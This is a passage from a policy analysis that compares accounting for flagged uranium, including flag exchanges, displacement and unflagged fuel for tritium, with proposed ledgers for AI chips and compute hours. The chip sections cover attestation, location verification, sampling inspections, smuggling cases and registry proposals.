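- How much uranium the companies exchanged, and whether they did so before the enrichment above 20%.
- Who used the HEU, and for what.
- Whether any "phantom" material existed. Kerin called the claim unsubstantiated, which is weaker than showing it to be false.
- Whether anyone changed the recorded origin of South African uranium to avoid a trade ban. When a British MP asked about safeguards on such uranium, a minister replied that the arrangements were confidential, according to Hansard (1988) for 25 March.
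- What Australia knew about individual exchanges when they took place.

Kerin was probably right that the exchange followed the rules, but the affair showed that a veto over enriching a given amount of uranium gives the supplier little control if the holder can easily find an equal amount without the veto. Companies must now give an operational reason for an exchange, which helps because avoiding a supplier's consent is a poor reason. But the veto has the most force when other suitable uranium is hard to find.

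### Whether imports free other uranium for weapons

Critics of uranium exports make a different objection, known as the displacement argument, which holds even if every flag is correct. A country with a weapons programme can burn imported, flagged uranium in its power stations and save its own unflagged uranium for the military.

The amount of uranium that imports can free for the military is the smallest of three quantities: the flagged uranium imported, the unflagged uranium that civil reactors would otherwise have used, and the military programme's uranium shortage. The figures below are invented and are in tonnes a year.

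| Situation | Flagged imports | Unflagged uranium that civil reactors would have used | Military shortage | Freed for military use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic uranium is scarce | 300 | 400 | 100 | 100 |
| Civil reactors already run mostly on imports | 300 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| The military has ample stocks | 300 | 400 | 0 | 0 |

A flag still makes a difference in the second row. Without it, the military could use the imports directly and cover its whole shortage of 100 tonnes.

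Officials in supplier countries usually reply that a government with a weapons programme gives it uranium first, and that weapons need little uranium compared with power stations. If so, the weapons programme would face no shortage, and a lack of imports would only reduce electricity generation. The reply is strong for a country that has finished building its arsenal and has uranium left over. It is weaker for a country that is expanding its arsenal and also wants to maintain its electricity supply, because its government may divide a shortage between the two programmes.

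Weapons also need little uranium, which weakens the official reply. The 96 large American power reactors use about 2,000 tonnes of LEU a year, according to GAO's *Nuclear Fuel* (2026). At 4.5% enrichment, with tails at 0.25%, one reactor needs about 190 tonnes of natural uranium a year. The IAEA's benchmark for one bomb is 25 kg of uranium-235 in HEU, which takes about 5.4 tonnes of natural uranium to make at 90% enrichment. Imports that replaced one reactor's yearly supply could therefore free enough uranium for about 35 bombs, if the country had spare enrichment capacity and wanted to make them.

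India is the clearest example of scarce domestic uranium. Before supplier countries lifted their restrictions on trade with India in 2008, fuel shortages kept its power reactors well below capacity. Its military programme drew on the same domestic mines. Imports for civil reactors eased that competition, although outsiders do not know how much extra uranium, if any, went to weapons. Better reporting by flag, which suppliers have sought from India, would not show this, since any domestic uranium freed by imports would carry no flag. A supplier would need information about India's domestic production and military use, or a limit on its production of weapons material.

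The argument fails for American warhead uranium. GAO reports that the HEU in US weapons comes from existing material, and that standing policy rules out enriching more for this purpose. In 2005 the government declared 200 tonnes of HEU surplus to weapons needs and set aside 160 tonnes for naval reactors, 20 tonnes for research reactors and medical isotopes, and 20 tonnes for dilution to LEU. With that surplus, the United States does not need Canadian imports to free uranium for warheads. But its supply of unflagged LEU for making tritium is limited.

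### Tritium and the supply of unflagged fuel

Tritium is a radioactive form of hydrogen that increases the power of nuclear weapons. About 5.5% of it decays each year, so the government has to keep replacing it. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a government-owned power company, makes tritium in two of its reactors by irradiating rods that contain lithium. The same reactors also generate electricity.

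Only unflagged LEU may fuel these reactors during tritium production. The rule applies to the whole fuel load, so TVA could not use a half-flagged load and attribute the tritium to the unflagged half. In 2016, GAO traced this rule to both law and policy. Legally, the cooperation agreements bar military use, and Australia's agreement names tritium. As a matter of policy, the United States also sets its own limits, which officials sometimes call encumbrances. It can lift those limits alone, but it needs a supplier's agreement to lift a treaty condition.

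The text clearly supports the strict reading, at least for Australian-flagged uranium. Suppliers asked for a promise about how their material is used, and this fuel provides the neutrons that turn lithium into tritium for weapons. The argument for a looser rule is that the uranium in the fuel never enters a warhead and the reactors would be generating electricity anyway, but that would satisfy only a promise about where the uranium ends up. GAO called in 2014 for the agencies to review the American position together.

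#### After Paducah

USEC stopped enrichment at Paducah in May 2013 because of high production costs, and the United States lost its only source of new unflagged LEU. The Department of Energy had relied on USEC alone since 1998 for the LEU it needed to make tritium. The New Mexico plant kept running, but all its output is flagged. E&E News' *The race to develop American-made nuclear fuel* reports that neither Urenco nor Cameco can supply LEU for tritium.

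The shortage was therefore of unflagged uranium. NNSA expects tritium production to need about 500,000 separative work units a year by the early 2040s. Urenco's New Mexico plant supplies about ten times that, roughly a third of the 15 million or so that American power reactors use, but none of it is available for tritium.

Flag exchanges were one way to make the existing stock last longer. In 2014 and 2015, three commercial fuel companies each made one exchange on TVA's behalf to preserve unflagged LEU for its Watts Bar 1 reactor. Officials expected perhaps one or two more a year. NMMSS does not record why companies exchange flags, so NNSA and TVA planned to report the number of these exchanges in their planning documents.

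These exchanges were a form of displacement. Suppose one fuel company holds flagged LEU intended for Watts Bar, and another holds an equal amount of unflagged LEU for an ordinary power station. After an exchange, Watts Bar can make tritium with fuel that may physically contain Australian or Canadian uranium. The flag moves to the ordinary station's fuel, so the supplier's total stays the same and the flagged quantity remains in peaceful use. But flagged uranium has replaced unflagged uranium in the civil sector, which leaves more unflagged uranium for the weapons programme.

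The government evidently thinks these exchanges comply with its rule against getting around peaceful-use commitments, and that view is well founded if the commitments cover only a quantity of material. A supplier that wants to stop such exchanges should negotiate a ban on those that release uranium for military use, because checking its balance more carefully would not prevent them.

An annual national balance also would not show whether TVA had loaded flagged fuel for tritium production, because Watts Bar is a commercial power station and its fuel would be counted in the same total as any other reactor's. The restraint works because American officials check the flag before they choose the fuel. Their willingness to plan an expensive replacement for Paducah is better evidence that the flag restrains them than the annual balance is.

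#### When the unflagged LEU runs out

The estimated date has moved back by well over a decade since Paducah closed.

| Date of estimate | How long unflagged LEU for tritium should last | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Through 2027 | The stock then planned for tritium |
| 2015 | Until some time from 2038 to 2041 | Diluting more HEU, together with flag exchanges and other measures |
| August 2026 | Until the early 2040s | Completing the current dilution programme by 2027 |

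Most of the extra time comes from old military uranium. In downblending, a plant mixes HEU with less enriched uranium to make LEU. American HEU is unflagged because the government made it for national security, so the LEU can also be unflagged if the blending material is suitable. ExecutiveGov's *NNSA, Tennessee Valley Authority Partner to Down Blend Highly Enriched Uranium* describes an arrangement to provide unflagged uranium over seven years, with TVA handling storage through 2040.

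Downblending postpones the problem but uses up a stock of HEU that the country no longer replaces. Navy reactors also need HEU, and their allocation should last until the 2050s. Tritium work continues at a high rate, and NNSA reported record extractions from irradiated rods in fiscal years 2025 and 2026.

### New American enrichment

Uranium enriched in the United States can still carry a flag. Centrus operates 16 large centrifuges at Piketon, Ohio, to make uranium enriched to between 5% and 20% for new reactors. The design is American, but the rotors contain carbon fibre that came with peaceful-use restrictions, so the uranium they produce is obligated. Centrus told GAO that it chose this fibre because it cost less, and that it has since found an American-owned supplier. In February 2026, no centrifuge operating in the United States was made entirely of American components.

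NNSA plans three new sources of unflagged enrichment.

| Source | Planned timetable | Contribution to tritium |
|---|---|---|
| Large centrifuges at Piketon, with unobligated parts | 24 machines by 2028; limited LEU production in fiscal 2030 | About 100,000 separative work units a year from two cascades of 120 machines, or 20% of the need |
| Pilot plant with small centrifuges at Erwin, Tennessee | Limited operation from 2035; conversion to HEU production around 2049 | Perhaps limited amounts of LEU before the conversion |
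| Larger LEU plant, using either design or both | Built in stages; full capacity in the 2050s | The remaining 400,000 units a year |

The Piketon machines could stockpile up to three years' supply by the early 2040s, which would give some protection against delays. The larger plant is the main uncertainty, because the country needs most of its tritium-related capacity before the plant reaches full size. The small centrifuge has worked only in a laboratory. GAO found that NNSA's schedule did not cover the whole programme, so the dates in the table are best read as targets.

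NNSA estimates that the whole effort, including enrichment for the navy, will cost about $36.8 billion through 2052 and, in a preliminary estimate, $140 billion through 2105. Some of this spending would make sense even without foreign flags, since the navy needs HEU and the government wants secure supplies. But if flags did not matter, the United States could buy LEU for tritium from Urenco's plant in New Mexico.

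The government is also paying for civil enrichment. In January 2026 the Department of Energy announced $2.7 billion in awards over ten years. The recipients are American Centrifuge Operating (a Centrus subsidiary), General Matter and Orano Federal Services (The Washington Times, 2026). These awards should reduce dependence on Russian fuel, but they will help with tritium only if a recipient can show that its technology, parts and uranium are free of foreign conditions.

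When GAO published its report in August 2026, American law and policy still barred imported uranium, and uranium enriched with foreign technology, from national security uses. Future supplies for those uses will have to come from domestic mines and pass through the country's only commercial conversion plant, in Illinois. Barring imports is stricter than barring only flagged uranium, since some imports arrive without a flag.

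The Defense Department is developing small transportable reactors for its bases. The government has not yet decided whether their fuel must be unobligated, a requirement that could increase military demand for unflagged uranium. A reactor built for a base would be much harder to describe as peaceful use than a power station that supplies the base through the public grid.

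## Setting up the same accounts for AI chips

AI chips are processors for training and running AI models, and the American company Nvidia designs most of them. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced ones to China since 2022, and its licences for other countries limit who may hold the chips and where. Governments could track these limits much as they track conditions on uranium, with a unit, an account holder, a set of entries, a code for each supplier and a regular stock check. Chips would be easier to record than uranium because they are separate, numbered objects, but the entries would be harder to verify.

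### The unit and the account

Every chip has a serial number, and recent chips also contain a unique secret cryptographic key. The key lets a chip prove its identity to a remote computer, a process called attestation. A ledger should identify each chip by its key, because a smuggler can copy a serial-number sticker. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) suggests that inspectors read serial numbers as a first screen, then confirm them by attestation from the powered-on chip.

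Totals need a second unit, because chips differ greatly in speed. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, rates chips in points. It multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers the chip works on. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it about 15,800 points. The newer B200 has about 36,000. The ledger should list each chip by key and model, with points calculated only for totals.

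A data centre can serve as the balance area. One operator would be responsible for everything in the building, even if several companies own the chips. Warehouses, distributors and repair workshops need their own accounts, or chips would go unrecorded between the factory and the server room.

The table follows an invented data centre through a year.

| Entry | Chips | Balance | What closes the entry |
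|---|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | | 10,000 | Last year's check |
| Sale (new chips arrive) | +1,200 | 11,200 | Matching reports from shipper and receiver |
| Resale to another company | −300 | 10,900 | The supplier's consent and the buyer's receipt |
| Move to a sister site | −500 | 10,400 | Attestation from the new site |
| Loan to a university | −100 | 10,300 | Nothing, until the chips return |
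| Repair (failed chips leave) | −45 | 10,255 | The workshop's receipt |
| Repair (replacements arrive) | +45 | 10,300 | New identities, under the old chips' flags |
| Scrapping | −20 | 10,280 | A witness to the destruction |

The figure of 45 repairs is based on the failure rate in a study cited by Avellar and Grunewald, in which technicians at an American supercomputing centre replaced about 0.45% of 1,056 Nvidia chips a year.

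Scrapping a chip needs the strongest evidence because it ends the record. An operator could report working chips as dead and sell them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes verified decommissioning for this reason and compares it to the disposal of chemical or nuclear materials. A loan, by contrast, leaves the entry open, so someone has to ask about it when the return date passes.

### Flags from several countries

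Under the definition used for uranium, an obligation is a promise by the importing government. American conditions on chips mostly bind companies. According to Avellar and Grunewald, foreign resellers remain liable under US export law, but Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what happens after a resale unless they know that the reseller intends to divert the chips. To create a flag like the one for uranium, the United States would need an agreement in which a government such as Malaysia's accepted the conditions and reported on the chips.

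Other countries could then add flags of their own, since a single chip depends on companies in several of them.

| Contribution | Country and company | What a flag could cover |
|---|---|---|
| Design | United States, Nvidia | Every chip made to the design |
| Fabrication | Taiwan, TSMC | Every advanced chip from the factory, whoever designed it |
| Memory | South Korea, SK Hynix or Samsung | Every chip package containing the memory |
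| Lithography machines | Netherlands, ASML | Every advanced chip printed with the machines |
| Other production equipment | Japan, Tokyo Electron | Every advanced chip made with the equipment |

The United States already applies conditions to chips, but the other four rows are hypothetical. The last two have a precedent in the centrifuge flag on uranium from the New Mexico enrichment plant. A Dutch flag would need to cover only chips above a minimum performance rating, because ASML's machines also print chips for phones.

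A chip ledger can avoid the long list of combined codes in the American uranium accounts by giving each chip five yes-or-no fields. Consent is harder to handle, because if all five governments required prior consent to resale, a company selling 50 used servers might have to wait for five answers. The governments could solve this as uranium suppliers do, by agreeing in advance on a list of acceptable countries.

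Washington is already pressing the Netherlands and Japan to align their rules with its own. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes the MATCH Act, a bill that would restrict sales and servicing of ASML's and Tokyo Electron's machines and give partner countries 150 days to adjust their controls. The bill would not put a Dutch or Japanese condition on the chips themselves.

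### Counting chips one by one

Uranium plants use bulk accounting, which means measuring material that has no separate items to count. Chips allow item accounting, in which the operator counts identifiable objects, as nuclear operators do for sealed fuel assemblies.

A data centre never mixes chips the way a plant mixes uranium, so each flag can stay on the chip it arrived with. Chip accounts therefore don't need the equivalence principle, proportionality or pool accounting. The supplier can also claim that the very chips it sold are still where they should be, which uranium accounts cannot support.

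Measurement error also disappears. A data centre with 10,280 chips on its books should find exactly 10,280.

However, the check has to compare two lists of chip identities, not just count the chips, because the total would still be right if 20 chips had gone to a smuggler and the operator had replaced them with 20 others. Software could do this every day for chips that are running. Spare chips in boxes cannot respond to software, so someone has to open the boxes.

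### Where an exchange would still help

The best case for moving a flag from one chip to another is the replacement of a failed chip. When a workshop keeps a broken chip and sends back another, the replacement has to take on the conditions, and the broken chip keeps them until the workshop has destroyed it. If the broken chip lost them as soon as the replacement was sent, it could be repaired and returned to the market free of conditions.

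Inspections could create a similar need. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS ask owners to send in particular chips for checking, and that it keep a reserve stock to replace them while they are away. The reserve chips would carry the absent chips' flags for a few days.

Avoiding shipments is a much weaker reason for chips than for uranium. Servers travel by ordinary air freight, and an accident on the way endangers nobody. Avoiding a shipment would rarely justify the extra review, except when a delivery date is close and the right chips are on another continent.

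Governments would also have to define equal quality. Nvidia's published specifications for three related chips show why points alone will not do.

| | H100 | H200 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated performance (points) | 15,800 | 15,800 | 2,370 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 80 | 141 | 96 |
| Memory speed (terabytes a second) | 3.35 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| Link to other chips (gigabytes a second) | 900 | 900 | 900 |

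By points, 100 H100s equal 100 H200s, but the H200s have 76% more memory, which helps considerably in running large models. Moving a flag from the H200s to the H100s would free the better chips from the supplier's conditions. By points, 100 H100s also equal about 668 H20s, which have eight times as much memory in total. The simplest rule would allow flag exchanges only between chips of the same model and use points only for national totals.

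The definition should also include security features. If a flag moves from a chip that can attest to its location to one that cannot, the supplier loses a means of checking. Location matters more for chips than for uranium, because many conditions on chips exist to keep them out of certain countries. If a company exchanged the flags on 100 chips in Malaysia with 100 identical unflagged chips in Japan, the supplier's total would not change, but the chips in Malaysia would be free for resale. A government should refuse that exchange if it would have refused to release the chips in Malaysia directly.

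### Checking a sample

An inspector does not have to examine every chip. If D chips are missing from a list of N, and the inspector picks n entries at random, the chance of missing every gap is:

P(no gap found) = C(N − D, n)/C(N, n) ≈ (1 − D/N)ⁿ

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With 10,000 chips on the list, 100 missing and 300 checks, the approximation gives 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, and the exact formula gives 4.7%. So the inspector has about a 95% chance of finding at least one gap.

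| Missing from 10,000 | Chance that 300 checks find a gap | Checks needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | About 295 |
| 50 | 78% | About 580 |
| 10 | 26% | About 2,590 |
| 1 | 3% | 9,500 |

The number of checks needed depends on how many missing chips would matter. Nuclear inspectors have benchmarks, such as 8 kg of plutonium, but governments have agreed on none for chips. A BIS rule from November 2026 offers a possible starting point. It requires overseas data centres to have a licence to supply more than 12 million points to firms with headquarters in China, according to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026). Twelve million points is about 760 H100s. An inspector needs about 38 checks to have a 95% chance of detecting a loss of that size from 10,000 chips.

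These figures assume that the inspector recognises every gap checked. If smugglers have filled the gaps with replicas and the inspector spots only half of the replicas checked, the chance of finding at least one of the 100 gaps with 300 checks falls from 95% to about 78%.

Where the sample comes from also matters. If a country has a million chips spread evenly over 100 data centres, and one of those centres exists only on paper, then one chip in a hundred is missing. Inspectors who visit five sites at random have a 5% chance of finding the false one. If they instead draw 300 chip identities at random from a national list, they have a 95% chance of picking at least one missing chip.

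Avellar and Grunewald's return requests would make a national sample practical. The owner of a sampled chip would have 24 to 48 hours to ship it to a nearby American embassy, consulate or trade office, which would be difficult if the chip were in another country. An owner who failed to deliver it would face an investigation or an on-site inspection. The receiving offices would need secure storage and staff who can recognise swapped labels, so Avellar and Grunewald propose starting with a few places at high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

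### What American rules require now

BIS already receives much of what it would need for the sale entry, because exporters give quantities and end users in licence applications and export filings. These records add up shipments over time, like receipts in nuclear accounts, but do not show how many chips a site holds today, which would be the closing stock. The general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs.

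Data centres abroad that BIS has approved as Validated End Users come closer to keeping full accounts. They can receive chips without a licence for each shipment, but must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. Avellar and Grunewald suggest extending the inventory duty to others. This may be the easiest step towards a ledger, since the rule and the reports already exist.

The November 2026 rule widened the licence requirement, and companies now need a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion, Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. A sales executive at an American server company with a hub in Malaysia told Martin that customers who had already passed screening now faced further compliance requirements. He supported the aim but worried about "vilifying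 an entire region".

An earlier rule, from January 2025, would have gone further and set quotas. The FPS Review summarised these as up to 50,000 advanced chips for each country outside the closest allies, and up to 320,000 over two years for each company with national approved status. To enforce the quotas, BIS would have needed a running total for each country. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the new administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Case-by-case licences and the 2026 restrictions have replaced it, and neither requires a national balance.

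#### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require more. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require a way to verify the location of exported advanced chips. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* says exporters would also have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill in March 2026, and Avellar and Grunewald report that the vote was unanimous.

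The draft allows several methods. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections, company attestations (signed statements by the firm) and signals from the chip. Faisal describes a choice between location tracking and inventory monitoring. Inventory monitoring would give the ledger a legal basis, but a location check alone could confirm that a chip is in Malaysia without recording who holds it.

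The chip industry's trade association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could do the tracking. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, objects that the industry opposes deployment and then cites the lack of deployment as a reason for doubt. The campaigners have the stronger argument, since a small version already works and Nvidia now markets a larger one to its customers.

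On 3 December 2026 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, along with the MATCH Act and a ban on selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. The bill had not become law by 7 December, when Prokerala's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) reported that Senator Jim Banks was still urging the Senate to act.

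### Finding a chip by its signals

The leading technical method for locating a chip measures delay. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends a challenge to the chip. The chip signs its reply with its key, and the server times the round trip. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply after 1 millisecond means the chip is at most about 100 km away by cable. Using several landmark servers narrows the area.

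Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the accuracy of delay checks at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). With that margin of error, a check cannot reliably distinguish a data centre in Singapore from one just across the strait in Malaysia. It can easily distinguish both from a data centre in southern China, about 2,500 km away, because the round trip would take at least 25 milliseconds over a straight fibre. The method therefore suits a condition on which country a chip is in, but it cannot confirm which account the chip belongs to.

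A chip also cannot respond to timing checks while it is in a warehouse or on a ship, so the shipper's and receiver's reports have to cover that period. An owner can lengthen the delay by routing traffic indirectly, which makes a chip look farther away or leaves its position uncertain. Shortening the delay is harder, because no signal travels faster than light. But if the calculation assumes ordinary internet routes, a smuggler with a fast private line can make a chip seem closer than it is. Someone who took over a landmark server could falsify the times.

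The cost of verifying chip locations is modest. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and a landmark network $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide, and quotes a former Intel firmware engineer who did not expect the software update to take Nvidia much work.

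There is less evidence from practice. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* mentions a successful demonstration on H100 chips, which Avellar and Grunewald call rudimentary. A demonstration with willing owners shows that the timing works, but it gives little idea of how often the method would raise false alarms across a large fleet, or how well it would work if an owner tried to cheat.

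Nvidia's own tool, Fleet Intelligence, lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. In a statement of 30 November 2026, Nvidia said that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips and that it will require neoclouds (companies that buy AI chips and rent them out) outside the United States to use it. The company will also keep checking products at customers' sites after delivery. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement and did not say what happens to a neocloud that refuses. The tool relies on attestation that works only on Blackwell chips and the later Vera Rubin generation.

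*The Closing Window*, a paper from August 2026, proposes a stricter design in which chips must attest to their location to run at all. This would remove the main weakness of voluntary tools, which is that a smuggler can switch them off. But a network failure or a faulty landmark could then stop a lawful data centre, so governments would need to settle how long a chip may run between checks.

### What smugglers have done

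Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If that is right, it is more than four times as many as Nvidia's tool covers. Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so the estimate is a rough guide to scale and could be well off. There is no dispute that smuggling happens, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged it to senators in December 2026.

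The best-documented case concerns three men linked to the server maker Super Micro Computer, who are charged with helping to smuggle at least $2.5 billion worth of servers (Choudhury 2026, *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist*). According to Avellar and Grunewald's summary of the indictment, the conspirators replaced the missing servers with dummies that carried the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the data centre's law firm during the inspection.

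Prosecutors added a Chinese businessman, Shuwei Sam Shao, to the case on 8 December, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). He allegedly used his own companies to hide that the orders were for a firm called Megaspeed and for customers in China. The Justice Department said that another of his companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems. In a separate case, Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports the arrest of a California company owner over more than $300 million worth of servers. Courts have not yet tested these accusations.

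If the charges are accurate, comparing the shipper's and receiver's reports would not have exposed the Super Micro scheme, because a front company that orders for someone else will confirm the delivery. Checking serial numbers by eye also failed. Attestation would have caught the dummies, because a box with no working chip inside cannot sign a challenge. Requiring one of the chips to be sent in would also have caught them.

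Another case shows the value of starting the ledger at the factory. CSIS describes an allegation that the Chinese company Huawei obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. An account that began with Nvidia's exports would have missed those chips, while one that put a Taiwanese flag on every advanced chip leaving the factory would have included them. TSMC would still have needed to find out who the customer was.

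### Proposals for a registry

Proposals to account for chips one by one predate the current bills. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed a system for verifying compliance with rules on large training runs, in which chips would keep records of their work and inspectors would follow the chips through the supply chain so that the system covered all of them. Fist and Grunewald proposed a chip registry for export controls the same year. In 2024 IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* compared ways of locating chips and favoured the delay method.

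Later work has focused mainly on the supply chain and where chips are located. Commerce officials and Congress can require a location check now, but the training records Shavit wanted would need new functions on the chips.

Later papers describe the registry in more detail. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes tracking each state-of-the-art chip from fabrication to destruction, with producers, sellers and resellers reporting transfers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would also log each chip's declared use and audit the entries through facility records and surprise inspections. Avellar and Grunewald propose a narrower BIS list of serial numbers and owners. Ideally the list would include re-exports, but they doubt that every foreign government would cooperate with that.

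*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) considers whether developers could escape oversight by spreading a training run over many small sites. It finds a chip registry especially useful against this, because a scattered system is less efficient and needs more chips in total. If many registered chips stopped reporting their location at once, that would alert the authorities, so the developer would have to smuggle or make unregistered chips on a large scale.

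Most of these plans centre on a single database. For uranium, the governments on each side of the border keep separate databases and reconcile them. A single database is cheaper and has no conflicting records, but nobody holds a second copy to check it against for errors. A country like Malaysia would probably find two sets of books easier to accept, since it could keep the detailed list itself and report totals to Washington.

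### Objections

The most serious objection is that there is no equivalent of the IAEA to check the ledger. That work falls to BIS, the companies and perhaps private auditors. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, told a congressional commission that BIS had too little funding to deal with smugglers who have moved billions of dollars of chips. The administration has requested $450 million for BIS in fiscal 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald expect that to be too little. They suggest that BIS accredit outside auditors, but no such scheme exists yet.

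Even with a strong inspectorate, a chip ledger could miss chips that nobody declares. The IAEA once concentrated on declared facilities and failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme, as Avellar and Grunewald recall. Host governments could carry out many of the routine checks, as Britain's regulator does for flagged uranium, and this would suit countries that dislike American inspectors. Some of those governments also want the data centre business, so the supplier would still need the right to draw its own samples.

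Companies also worry about secrecy, because a list of chips reveals a firm's capacity and its plans for growth. This concern is real, but it isn't a reason to abandon the ledger. According to Faisal, Nvidia already requires neoclouds to name their customers and state each customer's needs before it allocates chips, so the supplier has much of this information. Applying the uranium arrangement to chips would limit further disclosure, because the supplier government would receive national totals by model, while individual records would stay in the home country unless they were sampled. Nvidia has not said whether BIS will see its location data outside audits, and customers could reasonably ask for an answer before they install the tool.

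Chips already sold are harder to account for. Many H100s are in use, Nvidia's attestation tool does not support them, and some have been resold several times. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends that governments track resales, require large computing providers to report where their data centres are, and offer incentives to small owners who move their chips into large ones. *The Closing Window* warns that the task gets harder as more chips go to small buyers. A ledger would need an opening declaration, like the initial inventory that operators file when a country joins the EU, and a separate code for chips whose history nobody can establish. Unlike depleted uranium, which stays in the accounts for generations, a chip from 2022 loses most of its importance as faster models replace it, so gaps in its history matter less over time.

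Suppliers that stay out of the system limit it more permanently. Chinese factories would not report to an American ledger, and China's government wants its companies to use domestic chips. Lohn noted in April 2026 that China had bought none of the chips made available when the United States loosened its controls. The displacement argument also applies, since a Chinese company that rents or imports flagged chips for civil work can leave domestic ones free for the military. To detect this, a government would need to know how many chips Chinese factories produce and who receives them, which even a complete ledger of American chips would not show.

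## Setting up the same accounts for compute hours

A company can use an AI chip without buying or importing it, by renting time on it from a cloud provider abroad. A chip ledger would correctly show the chip in its approved data centre throughout, so a supplier that cares what its chips are used for also has to account for their time. The unit is the compute hour, which is one hour's use of one AI chip of a stated type.

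Compute hours, like uranium, are interchangeable. A customer who rents 1,000 H100s for a day does not mind which 1,000 they are. But a data centre cannot store unused hours, so an inspector has no stock to count at the end of the year. The account has to be based on logs, or on physical traces that someone recorded at the time.

Compute hours resemble separative work, the service that a uranium enrichment plant sells. Any flag that comes with separative work goes on the enriched uranium, as at the New Mexico plant, and inspectors can measure that uranium years later. Compute hours produce answers to users' requests or trained models, which are harder to flag.

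### The unit and its conversion

Rules on AI training usually set limits in operations, the single steps of arithmetic that a chip performs. To convert a limit into hours, divide it by what one chip does in an hour:

hours = C/(3,600 × p × u)

C is the number of operations in the training run, p is the chip's peak speed in operations per second, and u is utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chip reaches. A chip with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second and 40% utilisation performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million chip-hours, which is about 290 days on 10,000 chips or 29 days on 100,000.

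Between October 2023 and January 2025, a US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. How many compute hours it takes to reach that threshold depends heavily on the chip and on the number format (how many bits the chip uses for each number).

| Chip and number format | Peak speed (trillion operations a second) | Hours for 10^26 operations at 40% utilisation |
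|---|---|---|
| H20, 16-bit | 148 | 469 million |
| H100, 16-bit | 989 | 70 million |
| H100, 8-bit | 1,979 | 35 million |
| B200, 16-bit | 2,250 | 31 million |

A limit in operations counts 8-bit and 16-bit operations equally. An H100 performs twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones in the same time, so a developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit reaches the limit in half the hours. The account therefore has to record the format. The points BIS uses to rate chips avoid this problem because they multiply speed by the number of bits.

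The number of hours also depends on utilisation. The H100 run in 16-bit format takes about 112 million hours at 25% utilisation and 51 million at 55%. An operator could understate its operations by claiming low utilisation. A cautious verifier would convert hours at the highest utilisation that anyone achieves in practice, unless the operator proves a lower figure.

Chip types are even harder to equate, because the exchange rate depends on the job. By points, one H100 hour equals almost seven H20 hours. But the H20 has faster memory, and memory speed often limits how quickly a chip can generate text. A company that runs a chatbot can therefore get much more value from seven H20 hours than from one H100 hour, while a company that trains models can get less.

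Hours on the same type of chip can also differ in quality. Training a large model needs thousands of chips working together over fast links, while answering users' requests needs only a few at a time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes groups of 128 chips with fast links inside the group and links to the outside so slow that they can carry text but not the results of training steps. A million hours from such groups would be no use for a large training run. Comparisons between two lots of hours should take this difference into account, as uranium accountants do with enrichment.

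A usable entry would therefore list the number of hours, chip model, number format, cluster, start and end times, and customer. Officials would convert the hours to operations or points only when calculating totals.

### Balancing the hours against the chips

Nobody can count last year's compute hours, but anyone who knows how many chips a data centre had can calculate how many hours it could have produced. The hours used, lost to faults and left idle must add up to that total. The table shows a hypothetical data centre with 10,000 H100s, which could produce 87.6 million compute hours in a year.

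| What happened to the hours | Million hours | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Answering requests for the operator's own service | 40.0 | Logs, with a sample re-run |
| Customer A's training runs | 20.0 | Invoices and saved copies of the model |
| Customer B's requests | 16.0 | Invoices and network records |
| Faults and maintenance | 2.6 | Repair records |
| Idle | 9.0 | Power readings |
| Total | 87.6 | Chips on the ledger × 8,760 |

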